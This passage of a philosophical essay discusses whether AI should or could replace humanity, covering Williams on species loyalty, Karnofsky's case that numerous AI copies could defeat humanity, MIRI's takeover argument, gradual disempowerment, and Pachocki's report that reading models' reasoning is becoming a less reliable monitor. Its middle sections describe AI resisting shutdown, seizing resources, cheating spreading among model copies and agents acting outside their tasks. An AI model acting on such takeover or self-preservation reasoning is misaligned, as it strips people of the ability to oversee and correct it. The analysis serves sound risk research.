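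In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns rejects the broad definitions. She thinks humanity would be over if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, even if human beings were still alive. But she thinks it would also be over if machines had reason, culture and flourishing lives and no humans were left. She therefore has to explain why it matters that the beings who have these things are human, and for this she turns to Bernard Williams.

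### Williams and the alien visitors

Shiller suspects that people resist replacement out of bias towards their own species, which he compares with bias towards one's own sex or race. Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* (1989) used the same comparison to defend animals. Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006) argued that favouring humans is not a mistake of this kind, and Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) reconstructs and defends Williams's argument.

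Williams starts from the idea, which Samuel later used against Sutton, that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Someone who rescues a human before a dog need not believe that humans are the most important things in the universe, only that they "matter more to us". Critics may ask for a better reason, such as humans' rationality or self-awareness. If those qualities count because people care about them, then being human counts for the same reason. If they are supposed to count regardless of what anyone cares about, the critics are relying on a cosmic scale of value after all.

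Some philosophers would reply that they are only imagining an impartial observer who takes everyone's experiences into account. Williams answers that an observer who really felt all the world's suffering would find it unbearable, and that anyone guided by this observer would want to "annihilate the planet". This is a serious problem for a theory that counts only suffering, but less of one for Shiller, who also counts happiness and wants the world to have much more of it.

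Williams then imagines visitors from space who are more intelligent and morally better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. Someone who thinks only qualities like rationality matter may have no grounds to resist, and Williams suspects such people would collaborate with the visitors. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people may defend its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He thinks people already have this loyalty and act on it whenever they help someone simply because that person is human.

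The case differs from Shiller's in two ways. First, the visitors might use force, so the urge to resist could come from the right to self-defense and have little to do with species. But if the visitors only asked people to stop having children so that they could settle on Earth, most people would probably still think they were entitled to refuse. Second, the visitors already exist and may need somewhere to live, whereas Shiller's successors won't exist unless people choose to make them. If people may turn the visitors away, not creating the successors is even easier to justify.

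Williams argues that impartial concern has no firmer foundation than loyalty to our species, but he does not show that it has a weaker one. His argument therefore permits loyalty without requiring it. A person who cares more about future happiness than about the species can still think replacement would be a fine thing to do, and Shiller claims little more than that.

### When loyalty becomes prejudice

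Williams pointed out that racists and sexists usually either give no reason for discriminating or invent one, such as a false claim about intelligence, while people who favour humans openly say that being human is the reason. According to Grau, the philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that racists could be equally open and treat race as their whole reason. Grau rightly answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and Williams admitted that the difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. But a racist who made no false claims would be no better for it, so openness cannot be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable.

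*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a philosopher's teaching notes from the College of Charleston, raises a question that Williams leaves open: what makes some group loyalties acceptable and others not? One answer is that it depends on how the loyalty affects outsiders. Racism harms people who already exist, whereas a couple who have a human child instead of a happier artificial one harm nobody, since the artificial child does not exist. By this test, refusing to replace humanity is easier to defend than cruelty to animals, which exist and suffer. Grau defends the moral importance of being human, yet finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

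Another test is whether people would allow others the same loyalty. Someone who resists Williams's visitors can accept that the visitors would also resist if their positions were reversed, but white supremacists have rarely accepted such loyalty in other groups. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, which defends Shelly Kagan's conclusion, likewise holds that a person can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced.

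By both tests, loyalty to humans would be much harder to defend once large numbers of conscious artificial beings existed. Denying them energy or space would then harm somebody, and they could ask humans to accept the same treatment. They would therefore have a claim to a fair share, though not necessarily to everything.

### Keeping what already has value

One can also object to replacement without any special loyalty to humans. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A museum with a good painting, for example, should not burn it to obtain a slightly better one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists Cohen's grounds: some things have personal value because of people's relationships with them, a thing can be valuable as the particular thing it is, and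 people should accept some of what they are given rather than try to reshape everything.

Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Replacement multiplied total welfare by eight in the example above, so the bias would prevent it only if existing value counted for more than eight times as much as new value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, describes a preference for existing things over ones that are "somewhat" more valuable, and Shiller promises a far larger gain. Quigley explains the preference by the pain people feel when they lose what they are attached to. This would give people alive today a strong reason to refuse replacement, but the reason would weaken if each generation were smaller and more attached to its artificial companions.

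Philosophers also dispute whether Cohen needed a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants the best outcome can count a thing's history as part of its value. On that view, an old cathedral is worth more than a perfect copy. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that judgments about Cohen's cases do not favour his thesis over standard theories, but it offers a new case that does favour it, at least for people who share his attitude. If history adds value, it would raise the human total in the example, though probably not eightfold.

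It is also unclear what Shiller's plan would destroy. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel favours an "object-affecting" version of conservatism, which suggests asking what happens to the valuable things themselves. Nobody would die early under the plan, so the loss would have to be of humanity as a whole or its ways of life. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, quoted by Torres, says that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and that human extinction would end singing, friendship and jokes. The successors Shiller proposes could presumably have all three. Whether they would be continuing human traditions or starting their own is close to Panickssery's question about how descendants differ from replacements.

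Scheffler's work also raises a problem within Shiller's argument. As Torres reports, Scheffler thinks that people who knew extinction was near would become despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value. If so, the harm to the last generations would be great, and Shiller's principle applies only when that harm is comparatively small. Shiller expects the artificial descendants to prevent this despair. They might if people came to see them as descendants, but he gives little reason to think most people would.

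### Successors as a last resort

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) support creating artificial successors only if humanity faces extinction anyway. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who reasons that if nothing outside the Earth has value, life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale. Williams would reject the idea of cosmic importance. Even if one accepts it, the argument does not rule out replacement, because Shiller's successors would also be sentient, conscious and rational. Once those successors existed, these traits would be less rare, and the universe would lose less if humans disappeared.

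Lavazza and Vilaça consider a slow threat, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that leaves time to prepare. They suggest humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, an idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a family plans to replace a dying girl with a robot. Nobody could build billions of such robots, so an algorithm would help choose which human characteristics to pass on. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of humanity's value because they could behave morally, carry on human culture, and perhaps even restart biological life from chemicals.

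Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), first objects that the effort of creating successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He accepts that prevention might fail, so some insurance may be wise. But he argues that successors would not be reliable insurance against a hostile superintelligence, which might take the computers they needed. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors could fight back. Erler answers that if people could build an AI strong enough to protect the successors, it should be able to protect people too.

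Erler's more important objection concerns consciousness. Some philosophers think that a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way. If machines can have all of these without feeling anything, then on this view people could in principle survive human extinction as unconscious robots. Erler doubts that such survival would be worth much. He asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read.

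If successors were conscious, the case for creating them as a last resort would be much stronger than Shiller's case for replacement. The alternative would be a world with no people, so neither loyalty to humans nor attachment to existing things would count against creating them. Erler therefore suggests reading Lavazza and Vilaça as arguing for conscious AI. On that reading, their proposed insurance against extinction would be worth having only if somebody learned how to build a conscious machine and how to tell that it was conscious.

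## The argument that machines could defeat all of humanity combined

Shiller's successors would take over because people decided to make room for them, but machines could also take over against everyone's wishes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that even AI systems about as able as people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together.

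Defeating humanity is therefore different from being more intelligent than humanity. A virus with no intelligence could wipe people out, and an AI that outdid everyone at science might never harm anyone. Karnofsky asked only whether AI systems could win, setting aside why they would attack. He thought that if they could win, people should already be worried, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried.

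### How many copies

Karnofsky imagined an AI system, finished around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Developing such a system costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent a fortune on developing Windows and anyone can run it on a laptop. Once the training is over, the same computers can run copies. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second:

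10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

The makers could therefore run about 320 million copies of the system for a year with the amount of computing used to train it. That is six percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. Karnofsky counted each copy as one worker, but if the copies ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees. They could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

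The count is much smaller for now, based on figures from 2026. A training run of 10³⁰ operations would occupy every AI chip in the world for about four months at full speed, so no company could attempt one. Suppose instead that a company trains its best model on recent chips with the computing power of a million H100s, more than half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The benchmark and hardware ratios used earlier to estimate working hours imply that those chips could run 23 million agents using a cheap model, but only 400,000 to two million using the best models. Two million is roughly the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and less than one percent of Karnofsky's 320 million.

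The difference may not last. If the number of agents such a company could run grew by a factor of 4.6 each year, the rate Li measured for the whole industry, it would pass 320 million between spring 2030 and spring 2031, several years before Karnofsky's date.

Each copy must also be able to do a remote worker's job, and Epoch AI's tests showed that the models of December 2026 can't do this reliably. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help could not yet overthrow humanity. But an attacker would not need every human skill. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI only has to surpass people in enough ways to become very dangerous.

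### Whether people could stop them

The copies would have no bodies, and people could switch off their computers. On the first point, Karnofsky argued that nobody would feel safe from billions of highly skilled people trying to bring down civilisation over the internet just because they were on another planet. He conceded that the possibility of a shutdown would make things harder for the machines, but he expected a large population of them to find some way to protect itself. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he called his examples of how they might do this speculative and did not estimate how likely any of them was to work.

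Large numbers don't guarantee victory either. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants ran British India, which had almost 300 million people. They could do so because most of the soldiers, clerks and policemen who carried out their orders were Indian, and British rule ended after enough Indians refused to cooperate. A population of AI systems would likewise depend on the people who run power stations and make chips, at least until robots could do that work. People would therefore have some power over the machines, but less each year if companies automated those jobs.

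Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can overpower the rest. Karnofsky answered that this balance of power would not help if the AIs shared goals that humans did not and were willing to cooperate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

Vaid's experiments on cheating give some support to both sides. Cheating spread readily among copies of GPT-5.6 Luna without their planning it, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test. If models from different companies differ this much in character, some would probably warn people about the others. A balance of power is therefore more plausible if the world's agents come from many models than if they are copies of one.

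Karnofsky expected warning signs, such as AIs caught trying to steal or lie. He doubted these would be enough, because civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance to win.

### Goals that nobody chose

Karnofsky's essay shows at most that an attack could succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have reason to attack. *The Problem*, a separate work that both men helped write, makes much the same case and concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction.

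The argument has several steps, and a person can reject any of them while accepting the rest.

| Claim | What someone who denies it could believe |
|---|---|
| AI will go far beyond human ability, including in science and military matters. | Something will stop it near the human level, or people will stop building it. |
| A superintelligence will behave as if it pursues goals. | It can answer questions without aiming at anything. |
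| Training will give it goals that its makers did not intend. | Training can instil the intended goals well enough. |
| Almost any goal gives it reason to gain resources and resist being changed. | Its goals can be modest, or include deferring to people. |
| It will be able to overcome human opposition. | Intelligence doesn't bring that much power, or other AIs will protect people. |
| People will not get a second try. | Weaker systems will fail in similar ways first, and people will learn from them. |

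MIRI makes a strong case that human intelligence is not an upper limit for AI. Like Patel, it cites progress in Go. It also notes that evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain because a wider birth canal makes it harder to walk, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

A machine can act as if it has goals without having feelings, as a chess program does when it defends its king and exploits its opponent's mistakes. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would avoid acting this way outside a game, but a company that wants an AI to run a project for months needs one that keeps working towards a result despite obstacles.

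Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about unintended goals by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to like sweet food and invented contraception. Developers similarly reward an AI for good results but cannot directly see which goals the rewards have produced. Pachocki, whose company trains such systems, agrees with much of this. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how it will apply its training to new situations.

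Pachocki describes two main ways to make AI behave well, each with a known weakness. Developers can have another AI score a model's actions against a written set of principles, but this works reliably only in situations similar to those in training. Or they can build on the good conduct a model has learned from human writing, but intensive training on difficult objectives may teach it to distort its own good reasons to fit the objective. He cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as an example of mixed results. The agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

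This falls well short of proving that the goals will be wrong. Developers choose their training data and can test and retrain a model, none of which evolution could do. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence supports the claim that present methods instil values unreliably, but Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that the remaining error would be fatal in a much more powerful system.

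A machine's goals may give it reason to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody built it to care about either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off. The robot also can't do it if somebody gives it a different goal. Resources such as money and energy would help with almost any goal.

But a machine could have a reason to do something and still not do it. Most employees would like more money but do not rob banks, because they also care about other things. A machine might care more about honesty or obedience than about finishing its task, and one that wants a single cup of coffee has little use for a power station. Yudkowsky would answer that even this machine could always make itself a little more certain of getting the coffee. This reply works only if the machine cares about tiny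 gains in certainty and has no strong goal that restrains it, so the argument depends heavily on the earlier claim that training cannot reliably supply such restraints.

### Babies, presidents and corporations

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind today's AI, has said that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, gives two in an article that the Australian Computer Society republished: babies control their parents, and American presidents control a country where many people are smarter than they are.

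Babies control their parents only because evolution made parents care about them. The example shows that the weaker side can be safe if the stronger side already has the right goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers know how to give a machine those goals. Good's claim about the last invention depended on the same condition, since it required the machine to be docile. A president's power comes from laws that other people obey and enforce, and no president has to control a population that thinks a thousand times faster. Walsh grants that Hinton has a point in broad terms, since apes now depend on human goodwill.

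Walsh also thinks that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, and that clever people overrate intelligence. The second point is a useful warning, because being able to design a weapon is different from having a factory that can make it. But Karnofsky's argument mostly avoids this problem because it relies on the AIs' numbers and resources. As for wisdom, a superintelligence that knew the limits of its knowledge might only plan more carefully.

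Walsh advises denying AI the power to act where mistakes would be disastrous. Australia already requires operators of critical infrastructure to guard against attackers, and there are safeguards against ordering harmful DNA by mail. He sees no reason why such rules could not work for AI. They would help, but they would have to stop an attacker more capable than the people who wrote them. Pachocki expects AI agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure, and he says there is now a narrow window for tightening the security of critical systems.

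Learning from failures would be the best protection, as it has been with aircraft and medicines, and developers already have AI failures to study. But researchers have to study systems that cannot defeat humanity and then rely on what they learned when they build one that can. If the more powerful system behaves differently because it has new options, nobody may be left to correct the mistake. This part of the argument is weaker if AI improves slowly, since each system will then differ only slightly from one that people have already tested.

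### What the victors would be like

If the machines won, their civilisation might not be a worthy successor to humanity's. Karnofsky expected it to follow, by default, whatever goals the AIs happened to have, and these might not include valuing beauty or trying to prevent suffering. If AIs deserve rights, he would prefer a compromise that let both humans and AIs live, but he did not expect machines that could defeat people entirely to offer one.

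Shiller's replacement would be good because designers would give the new beings happy lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody now knows how to choose a mind's goals in this way. A superintelligence with goals left over from training might not value happiness, its own or anyone else's. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not create other conscious beings or treat them well. Bostrom's paperclip maker is an extreme example. A machine that filled the galaxy with solved equations would be no better if nobody enjoyed them.

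A machine with almost the right values might also be bad. In his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no capacity for boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and most people would consider that future almost worthless.

The example shows that some omissions would be disastrous, but not that all of them would. People with no ear for music, for instance, can live excellent lives. Today's models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their goals may be less alien than those of a machine that learned only from equations. Yudkowsky would reply that a system can predict what kind people write without being kind, just as an actor can play a murderer without being one. Machines that seized control might therefore have good values, but nothing about seizing control would select for them, and machines willing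 to kill or imprison everyone would lack at least one important value.

### Losing control without an attack

Walsh's main reassurance is that superintelligence already exists. People collectively know how to build a nuclear power station, though no one person does, and competition and regulation keep powerful organisations such as Apple and Samsung in check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this reassurance may not apply to AI. Companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. If machines could do the work instead, people might lose control of civilisation even if no machine ever attacked or disobeyed anyone.

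Kulveit and colleagues think people influence the economy less through deliberate acts such as boycotts and strikes than by doing most of the work and most of the buying. For over a century, about 60 percent of America's output has gone to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If AI did most jobs, people would have little to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Young people who expected machines to take over a skill would also stop learning it, which would make people even harder to employ.

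Suppose people control an entire economy that produces 100 units a year, and AI raises its output to 1,000. If people keep control of 20 percent, they have 200 units, twice as many as before, but machines or automated firms control the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. If people's share falls to 5 percent of the 1,000, they have 50 units, half as many as before, and may also have to compete with machines for land and energy. The disempowerment is *absolute* when people can no longer meet their basic needs, and it could end in extinction.

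Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is one reason governments came to provide schools and political rights. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies when they invested heavily in education, which helped make them democracies two generations later. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have less reason to fear its citizens or try to please them.

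Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. But an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but matters less and less. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

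People would presumably notice all this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could struggle to pass laws against it because each kind of power affects the others. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes the laws harder to pass and the firms richer still. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

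However, people who lose their economic usefulness don't always lose power. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they are often the voters governments try hardest to please. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and is still a democracy, though many other oil states are not. If people own the AI companies and keep the vote, the economy could go on serving them for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is doubtful if disempowerment itself provokes strikes, new taxes and limits on AI.

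Gradual disempowerment seems less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because people would have many years and many elections in which to change course. But making every AI obey its owner would not prevent it, since owners could still lose their jobs, and later their influence, to AIs that obeyed them. It would also be a strange way to choose a successor, because competition would decide what replaced people. Sutton wanted people to be proud of their successor, and Faggella wanted people to set standards for it.

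### The warnings of September 2026

In his essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki writes that he expects AI's abilities to keep rising sharply and AI to play a growing part in its own development. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its reasoning models mainly by reading what they write while they work through a problem. It tries not to reward or punish that writing, so that the models have no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because the models have become much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

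He wants companies to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and governments to coordinate internationally. (Others have called for an outright ban.) His best argument for still building smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. A company may gain from making its product sound powerful, but it gains much less from saying that its industry should slow down, so his warning deserves serious attention. It is still one insider's judgement, and much of it rests on internal results that outsiders cannot examine.

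Three days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his reply, which TechSpot reproduces, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low but worried about a superintelligence that emerged from AI improving itself.

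Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take such a number for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton's figures show how loose these estimates are. According to *The Problem*, he has spoken of a 10 percent chance within 20 years and, in April 2024, of a more than 50 percent chance. Walsh reports that by December 2024 Hinton's estimate was 10 to 20 percent within 30 years.

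Such differences can arise even when people disagree only moderately about each part of the estimate. If each of the six claims in the table above has a 68 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has a 10 percent chance of being true. At 90 percent each, the total is 53 percent, and at 50 percent each it is below 2 percent. These totals include no deadline and leave out other routes to extinction, such as gradual disempowerment or people who misuse AI, so they are not forecasts of extinction.

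Even a rough estimate of the risk can be a reason to act. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was giving up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers reasons that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. The same calculation applies to any work that might prevent extinction, so it isn't evidence that mathematicians would actually lower the risk.

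For present models, there is better evidence than anyone's overall estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly light and based on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

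This is reassuring about the models of July but much less so about their successors, because AI companies are working hard to remove the limits that made those models safe. AI may also gain dangerous abilities before it gains more ordinary ones. AI agents still fail at much ordinary office work, but according to Pachocki they are already becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems.

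## Nick Bostrom's solved world and the end of human achievement

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life after somebody has built the machine, assuming it is as docile as Good required and everyone shares in what it produces. Bostrom calls this future a *solved world* because technology can do everything that used to take human effort. People in it might have nothing left to achieve, and they might also have nothing to live for. These worries are separate, since a person can have a good life without achieving much, and Bostrom answers the second better than the first.

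### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most writing about automation concerns people who lose their jobs. Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that Bostrom calls this *shallow redundancy* and considers it the easier problem. People without paid work can still exercise to stay healthy, study to learn a language and bring up their children. Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.

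In *deep redundancy*, those efforts stop being useful too. Tiny robots could condition a person's body during sleep, and AI could edit a new language into the brain. Bostrom calls this state *post-instrumental*, because nobody needs human effort as a means to anything.

Ending human achievement would take much more than an AI that beats all of humanity at research. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that a machine that downloads skills into a brain would have to read millions, billions or even trillions of connections between neurons, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there. An AI could therefore outperform all of humanity at research, perhaps for a long time, while anyone who wanted to know Italian still had to study it.

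Hammerton expects many readers to find such a distant problem unimportant. Bostrom replies that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases help people find out what they value. The second reply is better, because most people exercise partly for health and partly for enjoyment, and they could learn how much each reason counts only in a world where people stayed healthy without effort.

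### Bostrom's answers

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes, and ties to other people and their traditions.

Technology in the solved world could make people feel as good as they liked, which limits how bad life there could be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* adds that technology could also produce the feeling of meaning, as drugs and mystical visions sometimes do now. But a person could feel as Einstein did when he glimpsed relativity without having discovered anything.

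People could have rich experiences without making discoveries. With improved minds, they could appreciate literature and science far better than anyone does today, even if machines had written all the new books. They might run out of profound truths after a few thousand years, but Bostrom points out that some pleasures do not fade with repetition. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier.

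People who want a challenge can still pursue goals that someone has deliberately created. Climbers walk up Everest although a helicopter could take them. One person could also pledge to be sad unless another reaches the summit, so that the climb makes a difference to somebody. Astral Codex Ten finds this gimmicky, and it is, because the first person could solve the problem by dropping the pledge.

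Bostrom's last defence is more convincing. A robot might change nappies and teach arithmetic better than a child's father, but the child would lose the relationship with that particular man. Bostrom adds that people may want some services, such as those of priests, politicians and prostitutes, only from a human. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine can't fulfil that hope for them. These purposes survive however good machines become, because they depend on who does something rather than how well it is done, but they last only as long as people keep caring who does it.

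Whether all this makes a life meaningful depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that people must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and Bostrom concedes that they could not do this if their efforts were wholly redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good would not be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that a plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure would make up for lost meaning.

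### What makes something an achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defined an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result. Buying a winning lottery ticket doesn't qualify, however large the prize, because buying a ticket is easy and winning is luck.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm build on this account. They judge an achievement by four things together:

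- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- what it cost in effort, time, training or stress
- how voluntary it was

They use this list to argue that automation opens *achievement gaps*, in which valuable results keep coming but people play a smaller part in producing them. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may run further than before, so the job takes more effort, but she no longer does the part that took judgement. Someone who maintains the machines is like a member of a musician's road crew, who is necessary to the show but doesn't perform in it. People who design and supervise machines keep a larger part in the achievement, though even AlphaGo's designers did not come up with its winning moves.

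*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may cause achievement gaps, from a strong one. The distinction is useful because gaps in some jobs don't imply that people will achieve less overall. For example, the camera took work away from portrait painters but also made it possible to be a photographer.

One could argue that a machine is just another team member, since people have always achieved their greatest things in teams. Danaher and Nyholm accept this only if each person does something the team needs. If people became obsolete in Genewein and colleagues' sense, nobody would meet that condition. New kinds of work could not make up for the loss if the AI did those better too.

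### Who achieves what a machine discovers

The Clay Mathematics Institute now faces this question over a million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the prize's rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided whether to pay, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). The criteria above give different answers for different people.

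| Who | Part in causing the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles, with Fermat's Last Theorem | found most of the proof himself | about seven years |
| Alpöge, with the Riemann hypothesis | found the starting point and steered Claude, which outpaced him near the end | months, after years of training |
| Someone who gives an AI an open problem in a single prompt | chose the problem | minutes |
| Engineers who built the AI | made the system that found the proof, but not the proof | years |

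Alpöge achieved a great deal, though less than if he had found the whole proof. The person who wrote the single prompt achieved almost nothing, even if the theorem is just as important. The engineers' achievement is building the machine, and crediting them with each of its theorems would be odd, like crediting Wiles's teachers with his theorem.

The machine may not replace lost human achievements with its own. Danaher and Nyholm borrow a definition of effort as the capacity to overcome unpleasant experiences, such as a runner's wish to stop. If an AI feels nothing, it makes no effort in this sense, and it is at least as doubtful that it acts voluntarily. The world could then be full of discoveries that are nobody's achievement, though someone who measures difficulty by the skill a task demands could still credit the machine.

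### Games in utopia

Bernard Suits thought people in utopia would still have plenty to do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole but agree not to carry it there. Suits imagined a world where machines supply every good and people have all the knowledge they could want. One inhabitant builds a house although he could have one immediately, and another works on a scientific question although a computer holds the answer. Because neither needs to do this work, both are playing games. Suits concluded that game-playing is what would make utopia worth living in.

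This seems to conflict with a rule that Danaher and Nyholm accept, that people earn no extra credit by making a task arbitrarily harder. A surgeon who operates with one hand tied back is only reckless. But a climber's goal is to *climb* Everest. The helicopter cannot achieve that, so refusing it does not make the task arbitrarily harder. Danaher and Nyholm also treat a go champion's victories as achievements because they show excellence, even if the result has no value of its own. So games can provide real achievements, and in utopia playing them would be entirely voluntary.

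Suits raised a doubt about his own answer. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people decide that their lives are not worth living if they are only games. They would rather believe that somebody needs the houses they build.

The surgeon's case shows why they might feel this. People can do carpentry as a game without hurting anyone, but a doctor who switched off a better machine to treat a patient herself would risk the patient's life. Utopia takes away the achievements that prevent someone else's suffering, and for many people these matter most. Doctors would lose something real, but that would hardly justify keeping diseases.

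Astral Codex Ten has a different objection, that perfect knowledge would spoil the games too. If scientists could read a weightlifter's potential from her genes and knew the ideal training programme, a computer could predict every result, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, the best body would win. The objection is strong against sports that measure a body but weaker against chess or climbing, where a person can enjoy solving a problem even if somebody else knows the outcome. Bostrom also briefly mentions zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell would really die. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help.

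### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have lived with superior machines since March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, saying he would not be at the top even if he became number one. This suggests that being the best human was not enough for him.

Other professionals kept playing and improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves not previously played in the same position, and these new moves became more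 likely to be good.

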